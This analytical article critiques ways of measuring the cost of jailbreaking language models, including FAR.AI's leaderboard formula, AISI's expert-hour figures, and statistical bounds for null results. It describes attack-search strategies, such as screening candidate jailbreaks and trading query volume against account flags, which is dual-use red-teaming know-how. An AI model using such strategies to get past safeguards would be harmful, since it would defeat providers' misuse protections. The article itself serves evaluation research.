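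The score also doesn't count calls made in failed attacks, so an attack that stops after one call on a hard request gets the same 0 as one that stops after 250. And because the penalty depends on the share of the budget used, it isn't comparable between attacks with different budgets. Menon and Cheng allowed 250 steps for GCG and 20 for PAIR, so 250 steps of GCG could incur the same penalty as 20 steps of PAIR.

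Their results for PAIR show how little the cost-aware score can add to the ordinary success rate. On three small open models, PAIR's ordinary rates were 17%, 31% and 60%, and its cost-aware rates were 13.6%, 24.8% and 48%. Each cost-aware rate is exactly 0.8 times the ordinary one because PAIR used all 20 steps in these tests. For GCG, the cost-aware rates were 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points lower than the ordinary ones, but the researchers counted only the steps up to the best prompt, although GCG always ran to the end of its 250-step budget. An attacker can't know in advance which prompt will be best, so he would have to run all 250 steps.

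Menon and Cheng recommend reporting the score beside the ordinary success rate, which avoids some of the confusion. Together, the two numbers show roughly how late the successes came. But a tester who has recorded the number of calls for each request can publish those counts, and readers can then apply whatever penalty fits their situation.

### Dollars and elapsed time

The 2NL formula requires the number of parameters, which developers of closed models usually keep secret. The cost in dollars is easier to measure for these models because the tester receives a bill. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* used dollars to compare four models from different companies on one scale.

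Measuring in dollars also lets a tester add up unlike things, such as model use, rented computers, accounts and wages, but the total depends on prices. If two models resist an attack equally well and one costs five times as much per token, that model looks five times as secure. A price cut would look like a loss of security. Reporting the number of tokens and the price separately lets a reader recalculate the figure later.

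A dollar figure that covers only model use can also leave out the largest expense. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, 35 minutes of an expert's time costs about $58, the same amount FAR.AI reported for Grok 4.5.

Elapsed time matters when an attacker has a deadline, or when the developer may patch the vulnerability before the attack finishes. It is a poor measure of total effort because work can often run in parallel. In the tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, one run of 200 requests on a single graphics processor took 3 to 10 hours with GCG and 0.5 to 1 hour with the other two attacks. Ten processors could shorten the wait without reducing the computing required. Conversely, Beyer and colleagues note that their reduction in operations produces a similar reduction in time only if the software generates many answers at once.

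### Expert hours

For the best-defended models, most of the cost may be the time a skilled person needs to find a working attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports this time for some of its tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives background on the rise from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours that Davies described. Companies released the two tested systems between 2024 and 2025. Both tests concerned biological misuse, and each ended with a universal jailbreak.

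The two attack times behind the "roughly 40-fold improvement" described in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* measure different work. AISI's expert broke the earlier system in 10 minutes by finding and applying a publicly known vulnerability, so that figure excludes the time someone else had already spent developing the attack. The later system required a new attack, and most of the 7 hours went into developing it.

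A fair comparison would use the time to develop a new attack on each system, or the time to apply a finished attack to each. Applying the 7-hour attack again might take only minutes, until the developer fixed the weakness. The later system does seem to have been better defended, since an expert probably wouldn't have spent 7 hours inventing an attack if a public one had worked. But this doesn't support the factor of 40.

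The people who spent these hours were also unusually well prepared. Davies, who calls time to attack "a pretty rough metric", said in late 2025 that his team had worked on universal jailbreaks for two years, with most of the leading developers. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack, so the figure can't be read as the time an ordinary criminal would need.

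What a team learns in one test also reduces the time it needs for the next. Suppose the experts take 7 hours to break one model, then break its successor in 2 by adapting the same attack. The drop might mean that the safeguards got worse or, equally, that the experts got better. A team that had never seen either model might have needed 7 hours for the first and 10 for the second.

Experience can also make progress in defence look smaller than it is. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders improve. If a team becomes more skilled and still needs longer, the extra hours probably understate how much harder the target has become. To separate the attackers' improvement from the defenders', a tester could try the same set of old attacks first on every new model, or give some models to experts who have not seen the earlier ones.

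Later figures are hard to compare with the 7 hours for similar reasons. OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.5 system card that AISI developed a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak succeeded on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including tasks where the model acted over several turns. But the test covered a different kind of misuse, and OpenAI changed the safeguards afterwards. AISI couldn't check the final version because of a configuration problem, so the six-hour figure applies to the earlier safeguards.

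According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release and developed some of them within hours. Testers start each round with what they learned in the last, so the time a later round takes is the time someone who already knows the system needs to get past a fix. A newcomer would probably need longer.

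Hours pooled from many people have to be interpreted differently. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that one of Anthropic's defences withstood more than 1,700 cumulative hours of testing and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. That is about 240 times AISI's 7 hours, but the testers may have spent many of those hours on the same unsuccessful ideas. A hundred people who each work for 17 hours don't learn as much as one person who works for 1,700. The number of people, their skill and how much they shared with each other affect what the total means.

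Automation will make expert hours harder to interpret. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against well-defended systems. With such a tool, experts do most of their work once, when they build it, and each new target mainly requires computing and queries. A report that gave only the expert hours for the latest target would leave out the time spent building the tool, the computing and the queries, and so would make the attack look far easier than it was.

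### Queries that trigger a flag

A query that looks malicious can cost the attacker more than the provider charges for it, because the provider may flag it, watch the account more closely or close the account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr argued in 2023 that a simple query count is misleading for attacks on automated classifiers, because queries detected as malicious are more expensive than the rest.

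According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, an account that reaches certain thresholds for cyber risk may go to automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. OpenAI may then restrict what the account can do, suspend it or ban it.

A simple way to include this cost is to give flagged queries an additional price:

total cost = (queries × price per query) + (flagged queries × cost per flag)

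Suppose each query costs 1 cent, the provider closes an account after five flags, and a replacement account costs $20. Each flag then costs $4 on average. The following attacks are invented:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Flagged queries | 100 | 10 |
| Cost of queries | $10 | $50 |
| Cost of lost accounts | $400 | $40 |
| Total | $410 | $90 |

Attack B uses five times as many queries but costs less than a quarter as much. A tester who counted only queries would recommend defending against the wrong attack first. Menon and Cheng's score would not correct this mistake, because it doesn't distinguish flagged calls from unflagged ones.

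The cost per flag varies between attackers. A ban may hardly matter to someone with a supply of stolen accounts, but it may end the attack for someone who had to prove their identity to get an account. OpenAI, for example, reserves its less restricted cyber features for verified users.

Tests tend to miss the cost of replacing banned accounts. Testers who work with the developer's permission presumably don't have to replace any, and outside testers can see a refusal or a blocked answer but not a flag that the provider records silently. The developer can see those flags, so it could publish the number of flagged queries alongside the total, and say how many flagged queries would have led it to close the account.

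## Turning test runs into a cost figure

Turning records of queries, tokens and prices into a cost estimate requires choosing what to divide by what. FAR.AI's leaderboard is a useful example because its technical report gives the formula, the settings and the effect of changing them. FAR.AI's tests of Grok 4.5 yield a price of $24, $206 or $954 for a universal jailbreak in cyber, depending on the method.

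### The test

To compare the four models, FAR.AI wrote 360 harmful requests, or goals, with 72 in each of its five domains. Half of the goals in each domain are requests for specific technical information with little legitimate use, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half are less technical but openly harmful.

The candidate attacks were 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 that a red-teamer made by hand. Running all 1,500 on every goal against all four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so FAR.AI dropped weak candidates early. It did this separately for each model and domain:

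| Stage | Goals per domain | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Success on at least 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | Success on at least 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | Success on at least 54, which makes the candidate universal |

The first stage took 240,000 attempts, a ninth of the full number. It probably lost few good candidates, because a candidate that works on 75% of goals has only about a 3% chance of failing on five or more of eight goals picked at random.

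FAR.AI also sent each model every goal ten times as a plain, undisguised request. At least one of the ten attempts succeeded for 15 of the 360 goals on Grok 4.5, for one goal each on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, and for none on Claude Fable 5. Even in radiological and nuclear, Grok's worst domain, plain requests worked for only 7 of 72 goals, so repetition alone would not have produced a universal jailbreak.

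The test conditions differed slightly between models, although *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* describes them as "identical". In the first stage, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium reasoning level, and the other two models ran at a high level. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the medium setting should have made Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol easier to attack, yet they were the two models that withstood the attacks.

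### The formula

To get from these results to a price, FAR.AI imagines an attacker who has the whole pool of candidates and tries them in random order. He gives each one a short screening test, puts the survivors through a longer confirmation test, and stops at the first candidate that passes. FAR.AI did not carry out this attack. It calculates what the attacker would spend on average, using the success rates from its own three-stage test:

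cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × correction for near-duplicates

The price per attempt is the average cost of an attempt's tokens at the provider's prices. It covers the target's tokens, so it seems to leave out the judge, which called another model three times for every answer.

The number of attempts per candidate depends on how many candidates survive the screen. FAR.AI assumes 8 attempts for screening and 103 for confirmation, and the first 8 count towards the 103. If s is the average chance of passing the screen, then:

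attempts per candidate = 8 + s × 95

To find the number of candidates per success, FAR.AI weights each candidate by its chance of passing the screen multiplied by its chance of passing confirmation. It then divides the number of candidates by the sum of the weights. If 1,000 candidates have weights that add up to 20, the attacker can expect to try 50 candidates for each success.

FAR.AI adjusts each measured success rate before it calculates the chance of passing confirmation. A rate of 50% or less becomes zero, a rate of 90% or more becomes 100%, and rates in between are scaled linearly to between 30% and 100%. FAR.AI calls this a discount, but it raises every rate between about 77% and 100%. For example, a candidate that worked on 85% of goals is treated as if it worked on 91%.

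As a hypothetical example, suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 5% of candidates pass the screen, the attacker expects to try 50 candidates, and the correction factor for near-duplicates is 3. Each candidate takes 12.75 attempts on average, so the total cost is $0.05 × 12.75 × 50 × 3, or about $96.

### Where the 103 attempts come from

A jailbreak that works on 75% of goals in the long run may do better or worse than that in a short test. FAR.AI chose the length of its confirmation test to meet two requirements:

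- A candidate with a true success rate of 75% should have at most a 5% chance of passing.
- A candidate with a true success rate of 85% should have at least an 80% chance of passing.

If a candidate has true rate p, its measured rate over n attempts has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). To meet the 5% requirement, the pass mark must be at least 1.645 standard deviations above 75%. To meet the 80% requirement, it must be at least 0.842 standard deviations below 85%. The shortest test that satisfies both is the one in which these two distances exactly fill the gap of 10 percentage points:

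1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / n) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / n) = 0.10

Multiplying both sides by √n gives 0.712 + 0.301 = 0.10 × √n. So √n is about 10.13 and n is about 102.6, which rounds up to 103.

The pass mark for this test should be about 82%, or 85 successes out of 103. But FAR.AI's formula counts a candidate as confirmed at 78 successes, which is 75% of 103, rounded up. At that mark, a candidate whose true success rate is exactly 75% would pass nearly half the time instead of 5% of the time. The estimate therefore includes the cost of a more reliable test than the one the formula applies. A pass mark of 85 would confirm fewer candidates and so raise the estimated cost.

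A real attacker also probably wouldn't want this much certainty. Someone with 20 questions about one project could start asking them once a jailbreak had worked a few times, and skip the confirmation test, which would add expense but little benefit.

### Why a short screen saves money

Most candidates work poorly, and eight attempts are usually enough to show it. A candidate that works on 10% of goals has about a 0.5% chance of succeeding at least four times in eight, so with the screen the attacker spends an average of 8.5 attempts on it instead of 103. However, the screen also has about a 3% chance of rejecting a candidate that works on 75% of goals.

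The screen can reduce the number of attempts by a factor of at most 103/8, or about 13, and the reduction is largest when almost no candidates pass. In FAR.AI's results for chemical goals on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the screen cuts the estimated cost from about $3,300 to $307, a factor of nearly 11. For cyber goals on Grok 4.5, it cuts the cost from $954 to $206, a factor of less than 5. The smaller saving implies that about 15% of candidates would pass the screen, so the attacker often has to pay for the long test.

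### The correction for near-duplicates

Ten jailbreaks that are small variations on one idea reveal less about a model's weaknesses than ten unrelated ones. FAR.AI therefore raises the estimated cost when the successful jailbreaks resemble each other.

It measures the resemblance between two candidates by their overlap, which is the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. Components that every candidate contains don't count. FAR.AI then uses a formula from survey statistics, the Kish effective sample size, to work out how many independent successes the list is worth. If there are n equally good successes and every pair has the same overlap ρ, the correction simplifies to:

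correction = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

The cost is multiplied by a correction for overlap between jailbreaks. For ten jailbreaks, the correction is 1 if they are unrelated (an overlap of 0) and 10 if they are identical (an overlap of 1).

However, this correction doesn't fit the attacker that FAR.AI describes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates work. An attacker who tries them in random order finds one that works after about 48 tries on average. That average is the same whether the 20 are copies of each other or unrelated, because he stops after finding one.

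Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 1,000 candidates work and that any two of them have an overlap of 0.2. The attacker will succeed with the first candidate he tries, but the correction is 1 + 999 × 0.2, or about 201, so the estimate includes the cost of testing 201 candidates. Because the correction grows with the number of successes, it raises the estimated cost most for the models that are easiest to break.

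Near-duplicates do matter once the developer starts patching weaknesses. If 20 jailbreaks depend on the same weakness, one patch may stop them all, and the attacker has to start again. A tester could report this separately, for example as the number of unrelated weaknesses the search found. Multiplying the price by that number makes the result hard to interpret as an amount anyone would spend.

### Three prices for one jailbreak

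The three prices for Grok 4.5 in cyber answer different questions:

| Method | Price | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Spending divided by jailbreaks found | $24 | What did FAR.AI pay, on average, for each jailbreak it found? |
| Screen, then confirm | $206 | What would an attacker who screens candidates pay for one confirmed jailbreak, after the correction for near-duplicates? |
| Confirm every candidate | $954 | What would the same attacker pay if he gave every candidate the full 103 attempts? |

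All three figures are based on FAR.AI's test runs. The $24 figure uses the money spent and the number of jailbreaks found, and the other two apply the formula to the measured success rates and token costs.

The better-known figure of $58 is the same kind of average as the $24 but covers all five domains. Multiplying it by the 63 jailbreaks gives a total of about $3,650 for the random search on Grok. An attacker who cares only about cyber wouldn't pay for tests in the other four domains.

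FAR.AI goes beyond the simple average because a real attacker needs only one jailbreak, whereas the average comes from a search that found many. But if 30 candidates in a pool of 1,000 work, a full search tests about 33 candidates for each success, and an attacker who stops at the first success can expect to test about 32. The simple average is therefore already close to what this attacker would pay for a first jailbreak.

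The $206 figure is more than eight times the $24 figure partly because FAR.AI's second stage removed weak candidates before the most expensive test, and the imaginary attacker has no such stage. The formula also counts each candidate that only just reaches 75% as less than one success. The correction for near-duplicates is probably the largest factor, because Grok had many successful candidates and random combinations inevitably share some components.

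The choice of method even changes which domain looks cheapest to attack, and so which one a developer might fix first. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says Grok is weakest in cyber, based on the $24 average. By the screen-then-confirm method, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks, at $206 compared with $102 for chemical goals.

The $24 figure, though simple, seems the better guide for a buyer or regulator who wants to know the cost of getting one working jailbreak with FAR.AI's tools. The $954 figure is the cost to an attacker who wastes most of his money, so it is useful mainly for showing how much the screen saves.

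### Is the gap more than a hundredfold?

FAR.AI's headline result is a more than hundredfold gap in attack cost between the weakest and strongest models. The press release compares $58 for Grok 4.5 with more than $14,200 for the two models that withstood the attacks, a ratio of about 245. But the $58 is an average per jailbreak found, across all domains and without correcting for near-duplicates. The $14,200 is a lower bound for a single domain, taken from the screen-then-confirm calculation.

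FAR.AI also publishes screen-then-confirm costs for Grok and Gemini, which makes a fairer comparison possible. The last two columns divide $14,200 by each model's cost:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gap for Grok | Gap for Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | at least 139 | at least 46 |
| Biological | above $14,200 | above $14,200 | unknown | unknown |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | at least 104 | at least 36 |
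| Explosives | $164 | $316 | at least 87 | at least 45 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | at least 69 | at least 24 |

The gap for Grok exceeds a hundredfold in two domains. In explosives and cyber, the figures give a smaller lower bound. In biology, they don't show whether there is a gap, because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. The median costs across the five domains give a gap of at least 87-fold for Grok and at least 36-fold for Gemini.

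These are minimum ratios, so the true gap may well be more than a hundredfold in every domain except biology. The correction for near-duplicates also inflates the costs for Grok and Gemini, which makes the gap look smaller. So the headline may be right, but dividing $14,200 by $58 is a poor way to support it.

The figures for an attacker who confirms every candidate would give a gap of only about 15 for Grok in cyber. This gap is not very informative, because FAR.AI reports the same $14,200 bound for this attacker as for the one who screens candidates, even though the attacker who confirms every candidate pays for many more attempts.

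The gap also does not extend to attackers who search in other ways. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

### How much the settings matter

FAR.AI recalculated the costs while changing one setting at a time. The length of the screen has the largest effect. These are median costs over the five domains:

| Attempts in the screen | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
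|---|---|---|
| None | $925 | $3,300 |
| 1 | $129 | $323 |
| 3 | $122 | $285 |
| 8 (FAR.AI's choice) | $164 | $393 |
| 30 | $323 | $979 |

Screening each candidate with a single attempt already produces most of the saving. The cheapest screen in FAR.AI's tests uses three attempts, and an attacker who chose it would pay about a quarter less than the published median. A stricter screen also lowers the cost. For Grok, requiring six successes out of eight instead of four reduces the median from $164 to $120. FAR.AI varied the number of attempts and the strictness separately, so some combination of the two may be cheaper still.

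The number of attempts needed for the confirmation test depends heavily on the margin between a candidate that should fail and one that should pass. FAR.AI set this margin at 10 percentage points, which requires 103 attempts. A 5-point margin would require 441 attempts, and a 20-point margin would require 21. The estimated cost is roughly proportional to the number of attempts.

The estimated cost of a universal jailbreak falls when the threshold rises from 60% to 90% of goals. FAR.AI explains that a stricter threshold needs fewer attempts to confirm, and by its formula the number drops from 142 to 25. But a jailbreak that works on 90% of goals also works on 60% of them. An attacker who needs only 60% could run the cheaper test for 90% and keep whatever passes, so the easier goal can't really cost more. The formula partly measures the cost of reaching statistical certainty, so it isn't suitable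 for comparing thresholds.

FAR.AI concludes that the settings affect the dollar figures but not the ranking of the models, and its results support this. Grok is always the cheapest to jailbreak, Gemini is always second, and the bound for the other two never falls below $12,500 in the tests of the screen.

The size of the differences between models is less stable. Gemini costs 4.8 times as much to attack as Grok by the simple average ($278 against $58), but only 2.4 times as much by the median screen-then-confirm cost. FAR.AI's analysis always applies the correction for near-duplicates, so it doesn't show how much of the published cost comes from it.

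The figures all come from version 1.0 of the leaderboard (July 2026). FAR.AI plans to add new models as companies release them and to revise its methods. If a later edition changes the screen or the pool of candidates, the reported cost of attacking a model could change even though the model hasn't. FAR.AI could avoid confusion by recalculating the old results with the new settings.

### What expertise and tools are worth

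The random and expert pools differ in size, so their success rates are more informative than the number of universal jailbreaks in each:

| | Random pool (1,000) | Expert pool (500) | Ratio of counts | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | 6 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | 13 | 26 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that expertise increased the number of jailbreaks by an order of magnitude for some models. The count rose that much only for Gemini, but the success rate, which determines how long an attacker has to search, rose that much for both models. An attacker who drew candidates at random from the expert pool would need to try about two against Gemini to find one that worked, compared with about 53 from the random pool.

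The dollar cost would fall by a smaller proportion than the number of candidates, because the attacker still has to confirm the one that works and the expert's time also costs money. All 500 candidates came from one person, so another expert might do much better or worse. FAR.AI also made the red-teamer spread the candidates evenly over 23 basic approaches instead of concentrating on the best ones, which probably lowered the success rate.

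The prices also leave out adaptive attacks. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says the test is deliberately not the hardest possible one, according to The Cognitive Revolution's article about the leaderboard, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

FAR.AI's announcement says that some of the successful jailbreaks used components that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. The prices leave out this search, as well as the work FAR.AI did to build software for combining and testing the components, write the goals and set up an automated judge. A criminal with one project in mind could skip much of this work but would still need a way to try many combinations and recognise a useful answer.

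For attackers without the tools, the prices rank the models correctly but overstate the gap between them. If building similar tools took $10,000 worth of work, an attacker's first cyber jailbreak would cost about $10,200 on Grok 4.5 and at least $24,200 on Claude Fable 5, so the minimum gap would shrink from 69-fold to 2.4-fold. Once the attacker has the tools, each further search costs only what FAR.AI's formula counts, and the minimum gap is 69-fold again.

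## Reporting a cost when no attack succeeded

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could not calculate a cost per success for these models. Statisticians call such a result censored. The test reached its budget without a success, so the tester knows only that this search would have needed longer to succeed. The term is common in medicine, where if a patient is still alive at the end of a five-year study, researchers know only that the patient's survival time is more than five years.

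A censored result still contains information, because a long run of failures is unlikely if successes are common.

### The rule of three

Suppose each trial succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all fail is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

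p ≈ 3/n

If the success rate were higher than 3/n, n straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. So a tester who sees n failures can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/n. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. The rule is accurate for more than 30 trials, and even for 20 it gives 15%, close to the exact 14%.

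*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells an example from the 1983 paper. An established contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 people. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients. By the rule of three, its true rate could still be 1.8%, or 12 times that of the old agent. Zero reactions in 167 patients therefore doesn't show that the new agent is as safe as the old one.

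### What the $14,200 bound covers

In FAR.AI's random search, a trial is a candidate jailbreak, not a single attempt, because attempts with the same candidate tend to succeed or fail together. None of the 1,000 random candidates was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of three, at most about 0.3% of the combinations the toolkit can produce are universal against either model. But the toolkit can produce more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would be more than 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

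Timm and colleagues convert this rate into a price. Their cost formula divides the number of candidates by a weighted count of successes, and that count is practically zero when no candidate succeeds. They replace it with 3, the highest value the rule of three allows, so the attacker expects to try about 333 candidates for each success. They conclude with 95% confidence that, if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker "will have to spend at least $14.2k to find it".

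The calculation doesn't support that wording. It gives a lower bound on the average cost for many attackers who all run the same search, and some of them will be lucky. If 0.3% of candidates work and 333 candidates cost $14,200, the attackers' progress looks like this:

| Candidates tried | Spending | Attackers who have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | $720 | 5% |
| 100 | $4,300 | 26% |
| 231 | $9,800 | 50% |
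| 333 | $14,200 | 63% |

Most attackers would pay less than the average, because a few unlucky ones would pay far more. The test supports a much smaller figure. If the conversion to dollars is right, we can be 95% confident that at least 95% of attackers who used this search would have to spend more than about $720.

Elsewhere in the report, Timm and colleagues word the claim more carefully, limiting it to "a systematic attacker following our methodology", who "would likely need to spend" this much. That excludes experts and adaptive attackers. FAR.AI's own expert also failed against both models with 500 handmade candidates. The rule of three can't turn this failure into a bound for other experts, because one person's ideas are not a random sample of what experts could devise.

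### Why every model has the same bound

FAR.AI reports the same cost, $14,200, for every model and domain in which it found no universal jailbreak. The figure is the same whether the attacker screens each candidate with 8 attempts or tests every candidate with 103.

By FAR.AI's formula, the bound should change with the price of an attempt and the number of attempts per candidate. The companies charge different prices, and 103 attempts cost about 13 times as much as 8. The appendix on the cost estimates gives no reason for using a single figure.

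The figure is also hard to reproduce. Leaving aside the correction for near-duplicates, $14,200 for 333 candidates implies about 41 cents per attempt if each candidate gets 103 attempts, but $5.32 if nearly all of them get only 8. Even 41 cents is too high for Grok, since FAR.AI's random search against it made at least 40,000 attempts for about $3,650, or at most 9 cents each on average. If attempts in biology cost about the same, the formula gives a bound of about $3,100 for the attacker who never screens, and it could be as low as $240 for the one who does.

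The correction for near-duplicates would raise these amounts, but FAR.AI doesn't publish its value for these cases. It is also unclear what the correction would mean when there are no successful jailbreaks to compare.

In FAR.AI's sensitivity tests, the bound is $13,900 with a screen of one attempt and $14,200 with a screen of 30. If most candidates failed the screen, the longer screen would cost the attacker far more. The bound would stay nearly constant, however, if FAR.AI assumed that almost every candidate passed the screen and went on to the full 103 attempts. That would explain why both attackers have the same bound, but not why the bound is also the same for models with different prices.

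If this explanation is right, the bound is too high for an attacker who screens. At 41 cents per attempt, that attacker's bound for Claude would be about $1,100, and the minimum gap between Claude and Grok for chemical goals would be about 11-fold instead of 139-fold. Grok would still be cheaper to attack, but the headline claim of a hundredfold gap would no longer be supported. Until FAR.AI explains the figure, it is safer to quote the underlying result that none of 1,000 random candidates worked.

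### When the judge misses successes

The rule of three also assumes that the tester would recognise a success. FAR.AI's judge often didn't, especially in biology, where it missed 20 of the 60 real successes that human reviewers identified. The rates for the other domains were lower:

| Domain | Real successes the judge missed | Failures it wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 33.3% | 0% |
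| Explosives | 26.9% | 1.2% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 22.9% | 2.2% |
| Chemical | 19.0% | 7.6% |
| Cyber | 11.4% | 0% |

Suppose the judge misses a third of every biology jailbreak's successes. A jailbreak that works on all 72 goals would then score about 67% on average, below the 75% that FAR.AI requires, and would pass about 8% of the time. A jailbreak that works on 85% of goals would score about 57% and almost never pass.

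If a test recognises a working candidate with probability d, the rule of three becomes:

p ≈ 3 / (n × d)

With 1,000 candidates and d = 0.08, the success rate could be almost 4% instead of 0.3%. An attacker with a better judge might then need about 27 candidates instead of 333, which would cut the bound on his cost by more than 90%.

However, the judge may miss some kinds of success more often than others. It might miss answers in an unusual format but correctly score jailbreaks that produce ordinary text, in which case the null result would still be informative about those jailbreaks. Or it might miss successes on particular goals. If it missed every success on 24 of the 72 biology goals, no jailbreak could score above 67%, so failing to find one that did would be uninformative.

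FAR.AI's other results suggest that the misses are uneven, or that the miss rate is lower for strong jailbreaks. If misses in explosives were spread evenly at a rate of 27%, a perfect jailbreak would score 73% on average, but FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks of both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro there. In biology, 10 of the expert's candidates passed against Grok 4.3.

The miss rate also depends on how FAR.AI chose the answers for human review. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it took equal numbers of answers that the judge had accepted and rejected, which in biology meant 40 of each. All 40 accepted answers and 20 of the rejected ones were real successes, so the judge missed 20 of 60 successes, or 33%. If the judge accepts most of a jailbreak's answers, few rejected answers are left that could be successes, so the miss rate for that jailbreak may be well below 33%.

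If half of each candidate's rejected answers were real successes, a biology jailbreak with a measured score of 50% would have a true score of 75% and count as universal. FAR.AI could check this with little effort by having people read all 72 answers from each candidate that scored between 50% and 75%.

Less is known about the judge's performance on the models that withstood the attacks. The human review did not include Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It included 100 answers each from two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but the final labels contained no real successes for either, so the judge's miss rate on these models is unknown. Timm and colleagues say that the judge's errors don't affect comparisons between models, but they could measure the miss rate only for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%).

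The review of the older models makes it unlikely that the judge missed many successes on them. By the rule of three, successes made up at most about 3% of each model's answers. But the review is a weak check for universal jailbreaks. If 0.3% of candidates were universal, they would produce only about 0.3% of the answers, and a sample of 100 answers would probably include none of theirs.

The published miss rates may also be somewhat too low. FAR.AI had people reread the 84 answers on which the judge and the first reviewers disagreed, which lowered the overall miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. The second review did not cover the answers on which they agreed, so it could correct errors only in the judge's favour.

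### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

The rule of three shows which success rates a test rules out, but a regulator may also want to know how much safer to consider a model when no attack succeeds. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates this for fixed lists of prompts. The paper is a single-author preprint, but its mathematics is simple enough to check.

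Kaur compares two hypotheses: that a model gives harmful answers at rate p, or at half that rate. If a test of n prompts produces no harmful answers, the odds in favour of the higher rate change by this factor:

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

The evidence can also be expressed in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the odds. For a list of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark, the results depend heavily on p:

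| | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clean result at the higher rate | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| Factor by which the odds change | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| Evidence in bits | 3.78 | 0.375 |
| Belief in the higher rate, starting from 50% | 7% | 44% |

A test with no harmful answers is strong evidence against a 1% rate, because a model with that rate would probably have given about five. It is weak evidence against a 0.1% rate, because a model with that rate would pass more often than not. To change the odds tenfold, a tester needs 458 prompts when the rate is 1% and 4,602 when it is 0.1%.

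Kaur also says that at 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer. This is correct but easy to misread, because a single harmful answer also favours the lower rate, as Kaur acknowledges later in the paper. One harmful answer in 520 is fewer than either hypothesis predicts. Even at the lower rate of 0.5%, a clean result would occur only about 7% of the time, so someone who saw one might reasonably conclude that the true rate was lower still.

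These figures assume the prompts are independent. Many benchmarks contain groups of prompts built from the same template, and a model that refuses one prompt in a group is likely to refuse the others. If the 520 prompts came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would carry about as much information as 274 independent prompts.

A person's starting belief matters too. In the contrast agent example, Winkler and colleagues assume that the new agent's risk is probably similar to the old one's. With that assumption, their upper limit on the risk after 167 patients without a reaction is 0.11%, far below the 1.8% from the rule of three. For jailbreaks, by contrast, a reader should start with a strong expectation that a universal jailbreak exists, because AISI found a way past the safeguards of every frontier system it examined. One failed random search should not weaken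 that expectation much.

### Tests that can tell safe models from unsafe ones

A failed attack is informative only if it would have been more likely to succeed against an unsafe model than a safe one. Kaur illustrates this with invented success rates for a red-teaming campaign, in which an expert adapts each prompt to the model's previous answers:

| Success against an unsafe model | Success against a safe model | Evidence from one failed campaign |
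|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits |
| 90% | 85% | 0.58 bits |
| 90% | 90% | 0 bits |

One failure of the first campaign gives as much evidence as a clean result on about 4,400 prompts when p is 0.1%. The last campaign has the same success rate against unsafe models, but its failure gives no evidence about whether the model is safe, so a high attack success rate alone does not make a test useful.

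The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the expert sends 100 prompts, because each prompt depends on what happened before. Entering n = 100 into the rule of three would greatly overstate the evidence. To get a second trial, someone would have to start again independently, ideally with a different expert.

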